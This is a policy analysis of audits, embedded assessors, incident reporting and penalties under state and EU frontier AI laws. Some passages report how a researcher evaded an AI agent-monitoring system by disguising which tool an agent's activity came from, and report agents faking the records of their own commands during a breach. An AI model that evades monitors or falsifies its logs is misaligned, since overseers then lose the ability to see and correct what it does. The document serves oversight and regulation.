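Adequacy reviews take more work than compliance checks and leave more room for disagreement, so a company can't repeat them every week. It makes sense to check compliance continuously and to review adequacy at least once a year, and also after an incident or a large jump in a model's capabilities.

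### Who can review, and what each reviewer risks

| Reviewer | Access needed | What it can detect | How independence can fail | New security risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team that runs the control | The live systems it already operates | Broken alarms, forgotten permissions, odd reads | The team grades its own work | Its members can hide their own misuse |
| Compliance function | Approvals, access records, exceptions | Skipped steps and repeated exceptions | The executives it checks set its budget | More people know who can reach the weights |
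| Internal audit | Any record or employee, and a direct line to the board | Failures by the teams above and by managers | Auditors' careers depend on the company | Its reports collect weaknesses in one document |
| Independent auditor | Unredacted procedures, logs, interviews | Claims that the records don't support | The company chooses and pays the auditor | Outsiders hold sensitive notes |
| Embedded assessors | Live systems, staff and internal documents | Flaws that appear only in working systems | They befriend staff or hope for a job | They overhear secrets and hold lasting accounts |
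| Government inspectors | Legal power to demand records and enter | Concealment, and weaknesses several companies share | Political pressure or later jobs in the industry | One office holds several companies' secrets |

The team that runs a control usually notices a fault first. A storage team, for example, can try a forbidden transfer of a dummy file every night to see whether the alarm goes off. But the team may also know about a gap for months and put off the repair because reporting it would be embarrassing. It should therefore record its tests and their results in enough detail that somebody else can repeat the tests.

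Compliance staff are better at seeing patterns, such as one research group using emergency access every weekend. They need to read the logs but never the weights, and giving them access to the weights would increase the number of people who could steal them. Most will lack the technical knowledge to judge whether a transfer limit is low enough to stop a theft.

Internal audit should examine both the control and the compliance work, and report to the board instead of to management. For this to give the auditors much independence, the board has to appoint the head of internal audit and set that person's pay. The audit team also needs at least one person who can test a storage system, because otherwise it can only review the same material as the compliance staff.

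All these reviewers can make the same mistake if each relies on the previous one's report, so each should repeat a small part of the work from the original records.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315, in the enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly, sets these terms:

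- The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.
- The developer must retain an auditor every year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of working with specialists in the safety of frontier models.
- The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10 of the act, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail.
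- Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
- The auditor receives all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may restrict notes and copies and require the auditor to work on its premises.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

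The audit appears to be limited to Section 10, which covers the framework, the release reports and the summaries about internal use. The duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. Skadden describes the audit more broadly, as covering the act's obligations, but an auditor would have to start from the statute's wording.

The weak but truthful framework described earlier would probably pass this audit, and even the auditor's recommendations are about better ways of "ensuring compliance". Two clauses still let a determined auditor probe further. The framework must describe how the company reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it releases a model or uses one extensively, so the auditor can check whether that review took place and who did it. The assessment of internal controls must also cover the "designation and empowerment" of the senior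 staff responsible. A good test of empowerment is to ask for a case in which the responsible officer refused a request from the executives and was not overruled.

If the auditor criticises a weak rule, nothing in the audit clauses obliges the company to strengthen it.

The state may also learn less than the auditor, because the developer must provide the audit report on request, but "with redactions". The act exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests that its drafters expected the state to hold some. But no clause requires the developer to hand one over. It only has to keep an unredacted copy while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards. A legislature copying the Illinois act could close this gap by letting the state read unredacted audit reports on site, as suggested earlier for procedures.

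The first audits may not be very informative. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the duties to have a framework and to retain an auditor begin on the same day. An early auditor would therefore find little history of compliance with the Illinois framework, although most developers will have been following one in California since 2026. The Illinois act also does not say when an audit must finish, so the first public report could come well after January 2028.

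The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two House members released in June 2026, would require a licensed auditor to examine each large developer every six months. The auditor would verify compliance and assess whether the developer's measures are adequate to address catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). If a model later showed unexpected abilities, the auditor might have to issue a supplementary report. That would suit capability findings much better than an annual audit, since one new result can overturn a recent favourable conclusion.

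### California's rules for auditors

California is regulating auditors before it requires audits. The governor approved two laws on 9 September 2026.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider each applicant's technical expertise, conflicts of interest and freedom from control by the company it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, and these must take account of lapses in the organisation's own cybersecurity. This provision is sensible because an organisation with poor security could expose the weaknesses of every company it has assessed.

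The law does not require developers to hire one of these organisations. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January. Developers may still have a reason to take part, because an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

AB 1405 applies to people who sell audits. The legislature's digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), describes a public registry of auditors that the same agency must set up by 1 January 2029. From that date, auditors must register before offering or conducting a covered AI audit. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

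Auditors may not conduct an audit if they have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would have barred them from working for the company for 12 months afterwards. The digest of the enacted version mentions no such period, so an auditor may be able to sign a favourable report and apply for a job at the company immediately afterwards.

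Illinois will require audits a year before California's registry has to open, and it will have no system of its own for licensing auditors. Although a developer in Illinois may prefer an incompetent auditor, it will have to judge auditors' competence for itself until the registry opens.

### Proposals for outside review

Two proposals that predate the Illinois law address practical problems of outside review. Homewood and colleagues proposed third-party compliance reviews in 2025, and Brundage and colleagues proposed a system of frontier AI auditing in early 2026. Charnock and colleagues draw on both. They repeat the warning from Homewood and colleagues that employees may withhold or alter what they tell a reviewer because of anxiety, organisational pressure or legal concerns. The same employees may say more in an informal conversation than in writing, so a reviewer who only reads documents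 will miss some of what staff know.

Brundage's proposal describes a shortage of organisations qualified to audit developers. If a law required frequent audits too soon, developers might therefore hire auditors who can check forms but not monitoring systems. The paper on disclosure by Charnock and colleagues cites Brundage for the point that large, unannounced internal deployments could account for a disproportionate share of a developer's risk. An auditor should therefore start with a list of every model in use, including those not on sale.

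### Assessors embedded in the company

An embedded assessor is an outsider who works inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues describe two cases, both involving METR, which evaluates AI models.

In March 2026 one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors its AI agents. He found that changing one setting made an agent's activity appear to come from a different tool, so the monitors ignored it. Agents started by other agents were not monitored at all, but Anthropic fixed this bug within a day of hearing about it. Simple tricks also reliably got past the monitors, even when the researcher warned them about the attack.

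METR called the flaw in the setting "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An auditor who read the policy and checked that monitoring was on would probably have found nothing wrong. The case is good evidence that embedded assessors can find inadequate procedures, though it involved one person, one company and part of one system.

The second case, which followed the Hugging Face breach, was less satisfactory. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run. OpenAI also had the right to redact all nonpublic information except an agreed description of the work's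 scope and terms. Access that a company negotiates after an incident seems likely to be worse than access it agreed to beforehand.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. Assessors would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing any further request. It could redact sensitive details but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

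The proposal mainly covers how AI agents are monitored, what limits are placed on them, and whether models behave as intended. It includes the security of model weights only as a possible extension, which might begin with a pilot. A drafter writing a duty on weights can't adopt the proposal unchanged, because testing weight security means attacking the systems that protect the company's most valuable files. An assessor could do much of this testing with a dummy file as large as the real one, without needing permission to open the weights.

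Embedding an assessor in the company's office has a security advantage over remote access, because a thief who steals a remote assessor's login may get the same access. An embedded assessor can use a company laptop on an internal network, and the company can log everything they do. But the company loses some control over what the assessor overhears. An AI company's lawyers may also want less in writing because written findings can end up in court, as when a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach.

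The longer assessors work inside a company, the harder it is to protect their independence. An assessor who works alongside the security team for a year may become reluctant to embarrass it. Rotating assessors reduces the problem, but each newcomer has to learn the company's systems again. Charnock and colleagues suggest that co-workers based elsewhere periodically review the embedded team's findings, so that the team can stay and its knowledge isn't lost. They also discuss a waiting period before an assessor may join the developer or a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners have to wait a year. One year seems a reasonable limit for AI assessors too, because the field has few specialists and a long ban would discourage people from becoming assessors.

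### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of internal risk assessors. Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. According to Charnock and colleagues, only Anthropic committed to an ongoing arrangement.

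There is little evidence that either company has kept its pledge. Both of METR's engagements took place before the pledges, so neither fulfills them. The paper, which dates from the same month as the pledges, describes no team that had started work under either one. It is still unclear whether the companies have admitted assessors since then, and a regulator should not treat the announcements as proof of a working review.

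Each company could show that it has admitted assessors by naming their organisation, publishing the start date and terms, and letting them issue a first report. The terms matter as much as the date. Amodei proposed that Anthropic could redact commercially sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. Almost any weakness in a leading product is commercially sensitive, so someone other than the company should settle disputes over redactions.

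### Government inspection

An inspector can demand records that a company would rather not show, and can compare several companies. Other industries provide precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and a federal bank regulator keeps a continuous presence at American banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The Illinois act gives the state documents but no explicit power to enter a developer's offices.

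The European Central Bank's inspections show how to limit the security risk. When it inspects a bank, its team works in a lockable room and can read the relevant systems but not change them. An AI inspector could work the same way and leave all notes in the building. But being on site continuously does not guarantee that inspectors will judge competently, as the American meat inspectors showed.

Unannounced visits are useful because people prepare for announced ones. The disclosure paper by Charnock and colleagues cites research by Vinten and colleagues that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. This supports having audits, but it also means an auditor who announces a date may see better performance than usual. Vetting an inspector and arranging secure access take time, so the company and the government should do both in advance and leave only the date open.

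### Sampling an access log

Reviewers often check a sample of records because they lack time to examine them all. Suppose a proportion *p* of the accesses to a company's weights lacked approval, and an auditor picks *n* log entries at random. The chance that any one entry has an approval is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one unapproved access is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

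If 5% of accesses lacked approval, a sample of 60 would include at least one unapproved access with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If only 1% lacked approval, the chance would fall to about 45%.

| Accesses without approval | Chance that 60 entries include one | Entries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

If the auditor finds nothing wrong in 60 entries, the result supports the claim that fewer than about 5% of accesses lacked approval, but not that none did. An audit report that lists no exceptions should therefore state how many entries the auditor examined and who chose them, because the estimate does not hold if the company picks the sample.

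Sampling works well for finding sloppy habits but rarely catches a single theft. In the earlier example, 25 people each asked for access twice a week, or about 2,600 times a year in total. If one of those accesses was a theft without approval, a sample of 60 would include it about 2.3% of the time.

Software can compare all 2,600 entries with the approvals in seconds, so the auditor doesn't need to sample for that check. She should save the sample for questions that a person has to answer. With 60 entries, she can check whether the task was real, whether the approvers read the request, and whether the engineer deleted the copy afterwards.

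### What a missing entry does to the result

The arithmetic holds only if every access appears in the log. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accesses had no approval, and the people responsible for those 50 also avoided the logging system. The log would contain 950 entries, all of them approved. An auditor would find no unapproved access in a sample of 60, or even in all 950 entries, and would report a rate of zero when the true rate was 5%.

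An auditor should not assume that missing entries were lost at random, because people and models that break a rule have a reason to avoid leaving a record. Random losses do less damage because the remaining entries are still representative.

Investigators have already had to work with incomplete and falsified records. When METR and Redwood examined the Hugging Face breach, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because computing environments had been reset or had shut down early. Agents had also learned to fake the record of their own commands, which affected roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed. False entries are worse than missing ones because a reviewer can mistake them for evidence that nothing happened.

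If an access log had lost 10% of its entries, a clean result would be much weaker evidence. Suppose a sample showed that no more than 5% of the recorded accesses lacked approval. If every missing access also lacked approval, the true figure could be as high as 14.5% (5% of the recorded 90%, plus the missing 10%).

An auditor should therefore test whether the log is complete before sampling it. The auditor can compare it with records that a different team controls, such as the amount of data that left the storage system, or make some accesses on purpose and check whether the log recorded them. If 20 planted accesses all appear, the auditor can be fairly confident that the log misses fewer than about 14% of accesses made in the same ways. The test does not cover routes that the auditor did not think to try.

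The same check works for capability findings if the auditor starts from the computing records instead of the findings log, because every large test uses computing time that is billed to someone. If the bills list 40 test runs on an unreleased model and the log contains 31 results, the auditor should ask what happened in the other nine. Some will have crashed, but for the rest she needs to see the raw output and speak to whoever ran the test.

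## Enforcing the duty

An auditor can report that staff copied weights without approval, but only a government can penalise the company for it. The government can't penalise a breach it doesn't know about, and under the three state laws it would not learn of most breaches involving model weights.

### How a breach comes to light

Members of the public can report incidents to all three states, and some employees have legal protection if they report a danger. But outsiders rarely see what happens to an unreleased model, so the states depend mainly on developers to report their own incidents.

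California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same four ways. The California text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
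4. a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk (tests designed to elicit such deception do not count).

Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. Suppose a thief takes an unreleased model and uses it to shut down a chain of factories, causing $900 million of damage but no injuries. The developer would probably not have to report the theft, because the damage falls short of the $1 billion threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk. Even if the attack injures someone, the developer may never connect it with the theft, because it has no logs from the thief's copy.

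The emergency rule has a similar gap. Developers must warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But a theft that has not yet injured anyone is not a critical safety incident under the first category, so the emergency rule does not appear to cover it, even if the thief has threatened to use the model in an attack.

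New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, had a broader trigger. It also covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" (quoted in Willkie, 2025). The National Law Review lists theft of weights, unauthorised access to them and critical failures of technical or administrative controls among these events. Under this definition, the state could have learned of a theft before anyone used the stolen model. The March 2026 amendment replaced it with California's definition.

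New York may be able to restore some of the lost reporting coverage without a new statute. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the supervising office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, so the office could try to require developers to report any theft of weights. A developer would object that the legislature deliberately narrowed the definition and that the office cannot widen it.

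### Deadlines, and what regulators would miss

California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes this difference between California and New York.

The date a reporting period starts matters as much as its length. Suppose an attacker uses a stolen model to disable hospital equipment, injuring a patient. By 3 March the developer has good reason to believe that the model was its own, and on 10 March it confirms this. The report would be due by 6 March in New York and Illinois. In California, it would be due by 18 March if the developer "discovered" the incident when it formed the belief, or by 25 March if discovery means confirmation.

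The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice adds deadlines for companies that sign it. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, even if nobody has been hurt.

| Event | The three states | EU, for companies that signed the Code |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer copies a checkpoint to an unapproved server and no outsider takes it | No report | Probably no report |
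| A thief takes the weights, with no known harm | No report | Within five days, if the breach is serious |
| The thief uses the model and injures someone | Report, if the developer connects the injury with the theft | Report |
| A model deceives its monitors during internal use | Report, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Depends on what the deception leads to |
| A test finds a dangerous ability | No incident report, though a later risk summary may mention it | No incident report, though the Model Report should cover it |

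A state regulator might therefore never hear of a successful theft. A European regulator should hear of it, unless the developer argues that the act does not cover a model it uses only internally. Neither would normally hear of the small lapses that come before a theft.

The Hugging Face breach shows how uncertain the deception category is. The published accounts describe no injuries, so deception is the only category that could plausibly apply. Investigators found that agents had faked records of their own commands, which looks like an attempt to deceive the developer's monitors. The exception for tests may not help the company, because the agents were being tested on hacking rather than deception. But a state would have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and a developer could reasonably dispute that there was one.

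A better rule would require developers to report any suspected removal of unreleased weights from their control within 24 hours, even if no one has been hurt. Smaller lapses, like the engineer's copy, can stay in a log that inspectors may read. If companies had to report these too, officials would have trouble picking out the serious cases.

### Who may investigate

In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, but only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. New York has a similar division, in which an office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports and must consider passing them to the Attorney General. The Illinois General Assembly's act sends reports to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General at the same time, which is simpler and doesn't rely on another office to recognise a breach before the Attorney General sees the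 report.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the New York department has broad enforcement authority and has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade, so it may be better prepared than an emergency office to judge controls on weights. But the department's own power to punish is limited. It can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts, but the Attorney General has to go to court for the larger penalties.

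None of the three acts expressly lets officials enter a developer's offices or demand its access logs. An Attorney General would have to use investigative powers from other state laws or obtain the records during a lawsuit. Those records contain most of the evidence of a breach, so a law that requires written procedures should also give officials explicit power to inspect the records. The European Commission already has more direct powers, since it can request documents and evaluate the model.

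The state laws require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but their main penalty clauses apply only to large developers. A smaller developer with revenue of $400 million that hid an incident would break the law without facing those penalties.

### What the government must prove

A company can be liable for four different failures, and each requires different evidence.

| Failure | What the government must prove | The company's likely defence | Enacted law |
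|---|---|---|---|
| Having no adequate procedure | The controls were too weak for the danger | They were reasonable given what the company knew | The EU requires adequate protection; the states do not |
| Not following the procedure | What the company promised and what it did instead | The promise did not cover this case | All three states |
| Making a false statement | The statement was materially false or misleading | It was honest and reasonable | All three states |
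| Causing harm | The failure led to the injury or damage | Somebody else caused it | Mainly general liability law |

A claim that a developer's procedures were inadequate can succeed before anyone is harmed, as the SEC's settlements with investment firms suggest. As in those cases, the risk is judging the procedures in hindsight. A statute can reduce this risk by requiring courts to judge a procedure by what a competent developer would have known, including about recent incidents at competitors, when the company last reviewed the procedure.

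**Failure to follow procedures.** The states' penalty clauses contain no express intent requirement, so the government probably does not have to prove that managers knew of the breach. It is less clear when one employee's act counts as the company's failure. If an engineer broke a clear rule by copying a checkpoint, the state could argue that the company broke its framework because it acts through its staff. The company could reply that it had promised a system of controls, and that the system worked because a colleague found the copy.

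The written-procedure duty should specify in advance when a company is liable for an employee's violation. A sensible rule would make the company liable if a reasonable control would have stopped the employee, or if managers learned of the violation and did nothing. A company that detects an isolated violation, deletes the unauthorized copy and corrects the cause should not pay a penalty, because a penalty would give companies a reason not to look for violations.

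**False statements.** A developer may not make a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The invented company that limited weight access to 25 people would have a poor defence if it published that number without checking whether administrators also had access.

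New York's earlier version prohibited "knowingly" false statements and also covered omissions from required documents. The current version does not require proof of knowledge, which makes the state's case easier to prove. But it no longer mentions omissions, so a developer that leaves out an awkward fact may escape liability unless the omission makes the rest of the document misleading.

**Harm.** The acts do not create a separate penalty for causing harm, but the states can treat harm as a sign of a severe violation and seek a larger penalty, up to the cap. A victim would have to rely on general liability law and prove that poor weight security led to the injury, even though a thief decided to attack. New York's act preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible. Liability for harm can compensate victims, but a duty meant to prevent theft needs penalties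 that apply before harm occurs.

Developers have one more possible defence under California's SB 53, which does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between the developer and a federal body. A company doing secret government work might use this clause to withhold information about a model from the state, but it would have to show that the contract's terms directly conflict with SB 53.

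### What a court or regulator can order

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can seek or impose it | Attorney General, through a court | Attorney General, through a court | Attorney General, through a court | European Commission |
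| Express power to restrict a model | No | No | No | Yes |

The California legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million in response to opposition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Before the March 2026 amendment, New York's maximum penalties were ten times today's, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The original New York bill also let the Attorney General seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, but the penalty section of the current act mentions only monetary penalties.

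For weight security, the loss of the injunction may matter more than the smaller fines. If 900 researchers can copy a model, the urgent need is to remove their access, which a penalty a year later does not do. An Attorney General might obtain an order to remove it under some broader state law, but the frontier AI acts do not guarantee this. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. These orders do not necessarily stop work inside the company, so a duty on unreleased models needs an order that can suspend internal access.

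The state maximums also depend on how a court counts violations. None of the acts specifies whether 50 unapproved copies are one failure to follow the framework or 50. If each copy counted, the maximum would be $50 million in California and could reach $148 million in New York or Illinois ($1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other 49). However, a court might decide that a violation is "subsequent" only if it follows an earlier judgment. A drafter should define the unit, for example by counting each control that failed and each week the company left it uncorrected.

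Illinois also penalises a developer that fails to get the required audit. It cannot penalise a developer for breaking its Illinois framework until 2028, when the framework duty starts. Incident reporting begins a year earlier.

### The enforcement record to December 2026

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having High hacking capability. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that combined High hacking capability with the ability to work autonomously for long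 periods.

The allegation does not establish a violation. The Midas Project cannot sue for a penalty under SB 53, and only a court could decide such a case. But the dispute shows that compliance with a publish-and-follow law can depend on how one reads an ambiguous sentence that the company wrote itself. A regulator could prevent such disputes by requiring developers to record, before releasing a model, how they interpret each safeguard, so that they could not choose the most convenient reading afterwards.

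In August 2026, the month its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began, the European Commission requested information on AI developers' security practices. A request is an early step and does not mean the Commission has found a breach. It lets the Commission compare companies' controls before a theft occurs, which California's system of incident reports does not. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that gives false or incomplete answers to a formal request.

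New York and Illinois cannot yet penalise anyone because their laws start on 1 January 2027. California's enforcement is hard for outsiders to judge because the state's public records act does not cover incident reports or employees' reports. Starting on 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of incidents that does not identify companies. New York's first summary is due a year later, and Illinois's is due by 1 January 2029. A low number of incidents in any of these summaries would be poor evidence of good security, because most thefts of weights would not count as incidents.

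### When breaking the rule is cheaper

For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, a $1 million penalty is 0.01% of revenue. The European maximum of 3% would be $300 million. The alternative maximum of €15 million applies only to companies with annual revenue below €500 million.

Suppose a company that cares only about money can save *S* by delaying its security controls. If the government detects and punishes the delay with probability *p*, and the fine is *F*, the expected fine is *p* × *F*. The fine therefore deters the company only if *F* is greater than *S* ÷ *p*.

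If delay saves a developer $20 million and the chance of detection is one in four, a fine must exceed $80 million to deter it. California's maximum fine of $1 million would have an expected cost of $250,000, and a single fine of that size would not deter the delay even if detection were certain. A $300 million fine would have an expected cost of $75 million and would deter the delay as long as the chance of detection was above about 6.7%.

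This model leaves out several things that could make small fines more effective:

- The company may lose customers or government contracts if a court finds that it broke the law.
- Theft would hurt the company too, because a competitor might get its most valuable property.
- A court might count many violations. Eighty separate penalties of $1 million would match the $80 million threshold.
- The people who decide may fear for their own jobs even if the company can easily pay.

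Other omitted factors make the problem worse. Courts rarely impose the maximum fine, and a company may settle for much less. The company also pays the fine years after it saves the money. The main benefit of delaying compliance may be a faster launch, which could be worth far more than $20 million in a close race with a competitor.

An order to stop an activity can cost a company more than a fine. A company with annual sales of $10 billion would lose about $82 million in revenue if an order stopped all its sales for three days. A regulator should not stop all sales over a poor access log, but it could suspend work on the affected model until the company fixes its controls. That would remove the benefit of delay without requiring the regulator to calculate how much the company saved.

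### Penalties and candid records

A very large fine may discourage staff from keeping clear records. Lawyers may tell engineers to discuss a security weakness only by telephone, or testers may describe a dangerous result as "unexpected behaviour". The regulator then has less evidence and is less likely to detect a violation.

In the same example, if worse records cut the chance of detection from one in four to one in 20, the fine needed to deter the delay rises from $80 million to $400 million. The expected cost of a $300 million fine falls from $75 million to $15 million, which is less than the company saves by delaying, so raising the fine has weakened the law. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how strongly AI developers would respond to the incentive to keep worse records.

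A discount on fines can encourage companies to report their own breaches, but it should be available only if the company did not plan the breach, reports it promptly and gives up whatever it saved. Suppose a breach carries an $80 million fine and a one-in-four chance of detection. The expected fine is $20 million, so a company that has already committed the breach would rather report it if the reduced fine is lower than that. But if the reduced fine is $15 million, a company can save $20 million by delaying its controls on purpose, report the breach and keep $5 million.

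The law should also penalise tampering with records, such as deleting a log or disguising a test result, separately and more heavily than the lapse it conceals. A company should not be penalised merely for honestly reporting a near miss, though the regulator can still act if the company then ignores it. This distinction matters most for capability findings, because a tester has to decide how to describe a surprising result, whereas an access system can log reads of the weights automatically.

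### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if the company meets specified conditions. The three state laws contain a limited safe harbour for incident reporting. If a federal law or guidance document has equivalent or stricter reporting requirements, a state can designate it and let developers comply with it instead. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it still violates the state law.

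New York requires the company to send the state copies of its federal reports when it files them, so the state loses no information. Illinois will accept only a federal standard that also requires equivalent independent audits, but complying with that standard may count towards compliance with the whole act. California requires neither copies nor audits, so its officials could know less about incidents after a federal standard is designated than they did before.

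A broader safe harbour might protect any developer that follows an approved security standard. It would reassure companies that a court will not invent new requirements after a theft, and give smaller developers a tested set of controls to copy. The main danger is that companies stop improving their security once they qualify. Attackers' methods change within months, so last year's certificate could protect a company that knows its controls no longer work. Krawiec's criticism of compliance programmes that exist mainly for show also applies, since immunity increases the reward for looking careful.

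For model weights, it would be safer if complying with a standard reduced the penalty but did not remove liability. The company should lose the reduction if it knew of a serious weakness and did not fix it, or if its logs are missing. For findings, a safe harbour should protect people who record and report dangerous results in good faith, but never a manager who decided to withhold them.

### Certification by an executive

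According to the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an early version of the vetoed SB 1047 would have required many developers to certify their compliance each year. The chief technology officer or a more senior executive would have signed under penalty of perjury, so an executive who knowingly signed a false certificate could have been personally guilty of a crime.

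Personal certification gives executives a reason to check compliance even when fines are too small to deter the company. A $1 million fine hardly affects a company with $10 billion in revenue, but an executive who could lose their career over a false signature will probably ask harder questions of the people who run the storage systems and the tests. Their answers may reveal problems that middle managers have kept from senior management.

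The same pressure can also produce the wrong kind of caution. An executive who must certify full compliance may prefer a procedure too vague to break, or avoid learning about a problem until after signing. If the penalty is prison, honest people may refuse the job, and those who accept it may route every awkward finding through lawyers.

New York's Department of Financial Services already uses a more practical form in its cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers. Each year the company's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security must sign either a certificate of material compliance or an acknowledgement that the company did not comply. The acknowledgement identifies what went wrong and when it will be fixed, so executives can report a failure instead of signing a false certificate.

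An AI law could copy this arrangement and require specific facts instead of a general assurance of safety. The executive could certify how many people, including administrators, can access the weights of unreleased models, when the company last ran a simulated theft, and which hazardous findings missed their reporting deadlines. Personal penalties should apply only to executives who sign something they know to be false or who deliberately avoid checking. An executive who reports that 40 people have access when the policy allows 25 has given the regulator useful information, and should face less risk of a penalty than one who certified 25 without checking.

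## Choosing which government sets the rule, and its legal limits

A state legislature or Congress could require AI developers to have written procedures that meet a standard of adequacy, but neither had done so by early December 2026. The federal bill that comes closest, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would also stop states from enforcing much of their own frontier AI law, so the choice of government affects what the duty requires as well as who enforces it.

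### What states and Congress each do better

A company can't plan a defence against foreign intelligence services without knowing how they work, and much of that knowledge is classified. Federal agencies such as the National Security Agency have it and can brief a developer's security-cleared staff. A state office usually can't see that material, so it would struggle to judge whether a procedure could withstand a hostile government. It could still question a developer that lets 900 researchers copy a checkpoint, because doing so requires no classified information. The federal advantage is therefore large at RAND's two highest security levels and small for basic access controls.

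Companies argue for federal law mostly on the grounds that it would be consistent. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a December panel that state rules can conflict (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Some online safety laws, for example, require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. The CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this estimate rests on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it offers little evidence about a duty that would bind a handful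 of very large companies.

Conflicts over weight security should be rarer. If one state requires one approval for each copy of the weights and another requires two, a company can require two everywhere. Reporting rules are harder to reconcile because each state may require a different form by a different deadline, all while the security team is dealing with a theft.

States have acted faster than Congress, and three have frontier AI laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act with Representative Lori Trahan, called the progress of his AI bills "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But states have not tested an adequacy standard for weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while the more modest ones, which mirrored what companies already did, became law.

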